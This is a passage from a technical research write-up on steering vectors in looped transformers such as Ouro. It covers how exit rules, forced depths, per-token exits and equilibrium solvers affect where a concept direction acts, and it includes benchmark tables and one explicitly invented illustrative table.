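The stopping rule can change how many iterations the same model runs. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) compared Ouro's gate with simple rules based on the model's confidence or on how much its state or prediction had changed. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of commonsense, Ouro-1.4B averaged 3.94 iterations with the gate and 3.13 with a rule based on how much the state had changed. Accuracy was practically the same, at 72.8% and 72.9%. With the second rule, the model would stop on many questions before reaching iteration 4, where a researcher might have tuned a steering vector to act.

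The method for choosing an exit rule's threshold can also change which rule saves more iterations. Pagadala compared Ouro's gate with a probe trained to predict whether the answer would still change. Both had to stay within 1 percentage point of full-depth accuracy on development data. The gate saved more iterations on the test set when this limit applied only to the measured drop in accuracy, but the probe saved more when the limit also applied to an upper confidence bound on the drop. Reports of steering in a model with adaptive depth therefore need to include the exit rule, its threshold and the resulting distribution of exits.

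Running the model past its training depth is a harder test of a steering vector. The table's GSM8K scores come from *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts*, a public collection of files from runs of Ouro-1.4B at forced depths, and the other scores come from Zhu and colleagues. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and OlympiadBench contains competition problems that the model answers in writing.

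| Iterations | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, MMLU | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| Ouro-2.6B, MMLU | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| Ouro-1.4B, GSM8K | 63.5 | 75.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 74.2 | 72.9 | 70.7 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |

Multiple-choice accuracy declines slowly beyond four iterations, but accuracy on written solutions can fall much faster, probably because one bad token can spoil the rest of the text. Ouro-1.4B scores 59% on GSM8K at 10 iterations, 11% at 16 and below 2% at 20, where it repeats itself and doesn't finish its answers.

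The unsteered model has mostly stopped working by iteration 16, so if a vector fitted at iteration 4 also stops working there, that is not evidence that the concept's direction has changed. A fair test compares steered and unsteered runs of the same depth and includes a vector fitted at that depth. The files from the forced-depth runs contain hidden states from every iteration, so other researchers could check how directions related to correctness change up to iteration 20 without running the model again.

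Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro's replies to harmful requests kept getting safer beyond four iterations, while its benchmark scores fell. A refusal vector calibrated at four iterations could therefore cause too many refusals at eight, even if the vector's effect had not changed, because the model would already be closer to refusing without it.

Training with a random number of iterations can make predictions less sensitive to the exact number used. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, 2026) trained small models to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 60 digits. During training, some models always used one iteration per digit, and others used a random number within five of that. The models trained with random numbers of iterations stayed accurate over a wider range of iterations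 at test time, and their predicted answers changed less often from one iteration to the next. Their results also varied less between training runs.

Stable predictions can still be wrong. Widening the range from five to ten iterations on either side lowered typical accuracy on long inputs again, and Kuo and colleagues warn that random depths can stabilise a computation that doesn't generalise. Their results give some reason to expect a steering vector to transfer more easily between depths in a model like Huginn than in Ouro. However, they measured only predictions, which can stay the same while the directions behind them change.

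### When steering changes the depth

Ouro's gate takes the steered state as its input, so a steering vector can change how many iterations the model runs as well as what it computes. Adding v to the state just before the gate changes the gate's score by g · v. In the earlier example, the running total after iteration 3 was 0.51 and the threshold was 0.5. Lowering the score at iteration 3 by slightly more than 0.05 brings the total below 0.5, so the token runs for one more iteration.

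Steering can also change the number of iterations under other stopping rules. A confidence rule stops the model earlier if the steering vector makes the next-word prediction more certain. Under Huginn's convergence rule, adding the vector once at a late iteration may keep the model running because it makes successive predictions differ again.

Olszowiec and colleagues give some evidence that disturbing the state affects Ouro's gate. When they added noise at least twice as large as the starting state to Ouro-1.4B, the gate's exit probability at the fourth iteration was above 0.5 for 55% to 72% of generated tokens, compared with 44% to 47% with weaker noise or none. In Ouro-2.6B the effect was reversed. The mean exit probability barely changed in either model, which suggests that many values lie close enough to 0.5 for a small change to move them across it. The practical effect is uncertain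 because Ouro exits on the running total and a normal four-iteration run doesn't use the fourth probability, and random noise is also a poor substitute for a concept vector.

In the noise experiments, when the noise was at least four times as large as the state, both Ouro models' next-word predictions were more confident at every iteration than without noise, even though the text was broken or unrelated to the prompt. A confidence rule could therefore stop early on states that an oversized vector has damaged.

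A steering vector that changes the number of iterations can alter answers even if the concept itself has no effect on them. *Think-at-Hard* (Fu, You et al., 2026) trained an Ouro-style model from Qwen3-1.7B and compared its next-token predictions after one and two iterations. The second iteration corrected 8.7% of all predictions and turned another 2.1% from right to wrong. A vector that only delayed the exit from iteration 1 to iteration 2 would therefore have changed whether the prediction was correct for almost 11% of tokens.

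Subtracting the part of v that lies along g makes g · v zero, which would remove the direct effect on Ouro's gate. This works only for a write just before the gate. After a write in the middle of the block, later layers or the next iteration can turn the vector back towards g.

### Tokens that stop at different iterations

Per-token exits cause a further problem, because a later token attends to earlier ones that may have stopped at other iterations. A token that exits after iteration 2 has no keys and values for iterations 3 and 4, and the choice of replacement can matter a great deal. In the cache-sharing test by Zhu and colleagues, Ouro's GSM8K score fell from 78.9 to 18.7 with only the first iteration's keys and values, but changed little with only the fourth's.

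Mishra and colleagues also tried the method behind the fourth-iteration result on more benchmarks. They report that performance dropped to zero on many of them, which confirmed a result from an earlier paper led by one of their team. This makes the success on GSM8K weaker evidence for a common format across iterations.

Their own method, Ragged KV, uses the deepest version of each past token available without looking ahead. A token at iteration 4 attends to the iteration-2 version of an earlier token that stopped there and the iteration-4 version of one that ran to the end. Ouro was not trained for this, but the method works without any adjustment. In their evaluation on GSM8K, Ouro-1.4B scored 76.6% at full depth, 75.3% when tokens exited at an average depth of 3.05 iterations, and 72.4% at an average of 2.39. Running every token for exactly two iterations gave 58.8%.

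So later iterations can make good use of keys and values from iteration 2. This fits Kirin's finding that probes transfer between iterations 2, 3 and 4. Tokens almost never exit at iteration 1, where both kinds of evidence show a problem. But Mishra and colleagues point out that neighbouring tokens mostly stop at the same depth, so their runs mix depths less than the method allows. The scores also don't measure whether any particular concept keeps its direction.

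Tokens that run for different numbers of iterations receive different doses of a steering vector. If p is 0.95 and the researcher adds the vector at every iteration, a token that stops after iteration 2 stores a dose of 1.95, while one that runs for all four stores 3.71. Later tokens attend to both. If the researcher adds the vector only from iteration 3 onwards, tokens that stop at iteration 2 carry none of it. A later token can then receive the original concept from some parts of the text and the new one from others.

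In *Think-at-Hard*, a small network selects about 7% of tokens for a second iteration. Tokens in the second iteration can attend to both the first and the second versions of earlier tokens. A steering vector added only at the second iteration would therefore reach only the selected tokens, and later tokens could still attend to their unsteered versions. The model also adds extra weights to the block after the first iteration, so there is less reason to expect the two iterations to share a concept direction.

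### Separating changed content from changed depth

A steering vector can affect both the state and the iteration at which each token exits, so comparing a steered run with an unsteered one mixes the two effects. Two further runs can separate them, one with steered states and the exits from the unsteered run, and one with unsteered states and the exits from the steered run. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* already used this kind of replay to make its speed tests repeatable, running every request once to record each token's exit and then reusing those exits.

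The following refusal rates are invented to show how one would read the result.

| | Exits from the unsteered run | Exits from the steered run |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered states | 20% | 30% |
| Steered states | 35% | 60% |

Here the vector's effect on the state alone adds 15 percentage points, and the change in depth alone adds 10. Together they add 40, so the remaining 15 points come from their interaction. This could happen if, for example, the vector needs an extra iteration to take full effect.

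Three details matter in practice:

- If the model writes its own text, the runs soon contain different tokens, and an exit recorded for the tenth token of one reply has no meaning in another. The comparison should therefore use a fixed text and measure the probability of each token.
- An extra iteration can also bring an extra write. Keeping the dose constant, as in the schedule with later writes of strength 1 − p, prevents this from being counted as an effect of depth.
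- As in any steering test, a random vector of the same length serves as the control.

The experiment takes little compute with Ouro's released code, which runs all four iterations regardless of the gate's output. For a fixed text, one steered pass and one unsteered pass therefore provide all four combinations. With Ragged KV, each combination needs its own run because the exits also determine what later tokens attend to.

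### Models that solve for an equilibrium

Another way to avoid dependence on depth is to define the output as the state at which the loop settles. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, built such models with up to 770 million parameters and called them Attractor Models. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, first proposes an output state y₀. A smaller block T then looks for a state y* that satisfies

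y* = T(y*, y₀).

A numerical solver combines several past states to converge faster than applying the block repeatedly would. It stops when the remaining change is small relative to the state, or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. The block receives y₀ at every step. In a 60-million-parameter version, 99.7% of validation tokens converged with this setup, compared with 12.4% when y₀ was only the starting point.

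If the solver reaches the same y* every time, the concept direction at y* can't depend on how many steps it took. The dose problem also disappears if the researcher makes the vector part of the equation and solves

y = T(y, y₀) + v.

The solution then moves by about (I − J)⁻¹v, the same limit as for repeated writes. In the one-dimensional model, this is a dose of 2 for p = 0.5 and 20 for p = 0.95, however long the solver runs. Adding v between solver steps would be less predictable, because the added vector would become part of the path that the solver extrapolates.

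The stopping tolerance leaves a small dependence on depth. If p is 0.95, a remaining change of 0.1% of the state's length can leave the state 2% of its length away from the solution, because 0.001/(1 − 0.95) = 0.02. A weak concept's displacement might be no larger than that. A strong vector can also slow convergence so much that the solver reaches its step limit first, or move the state to a different solution. Convergence is also not evidence that different prompts share a direction, or that the best direction for reading the concept is the best one for writing it.

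Training also shifts most of the work from the loop to the backbone. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad found that the backbone learns to propose a state already close to the solution. All three model sizes performed best after a single step, and even decoding y₀ directly gave nearly the same quality, while Parcae kept improving until about eight iterations. Much of what a researcher might want to steer therefore probably happens in the backbone. Its layers have separate weights and run once, so concept directions there pose the same kind of problem as in any standard transformer. An operator who skips the solver to save time would also skip any vector built into the equation. With a single step, the dose would be 1 instead of the 2 or 20 at the solution.
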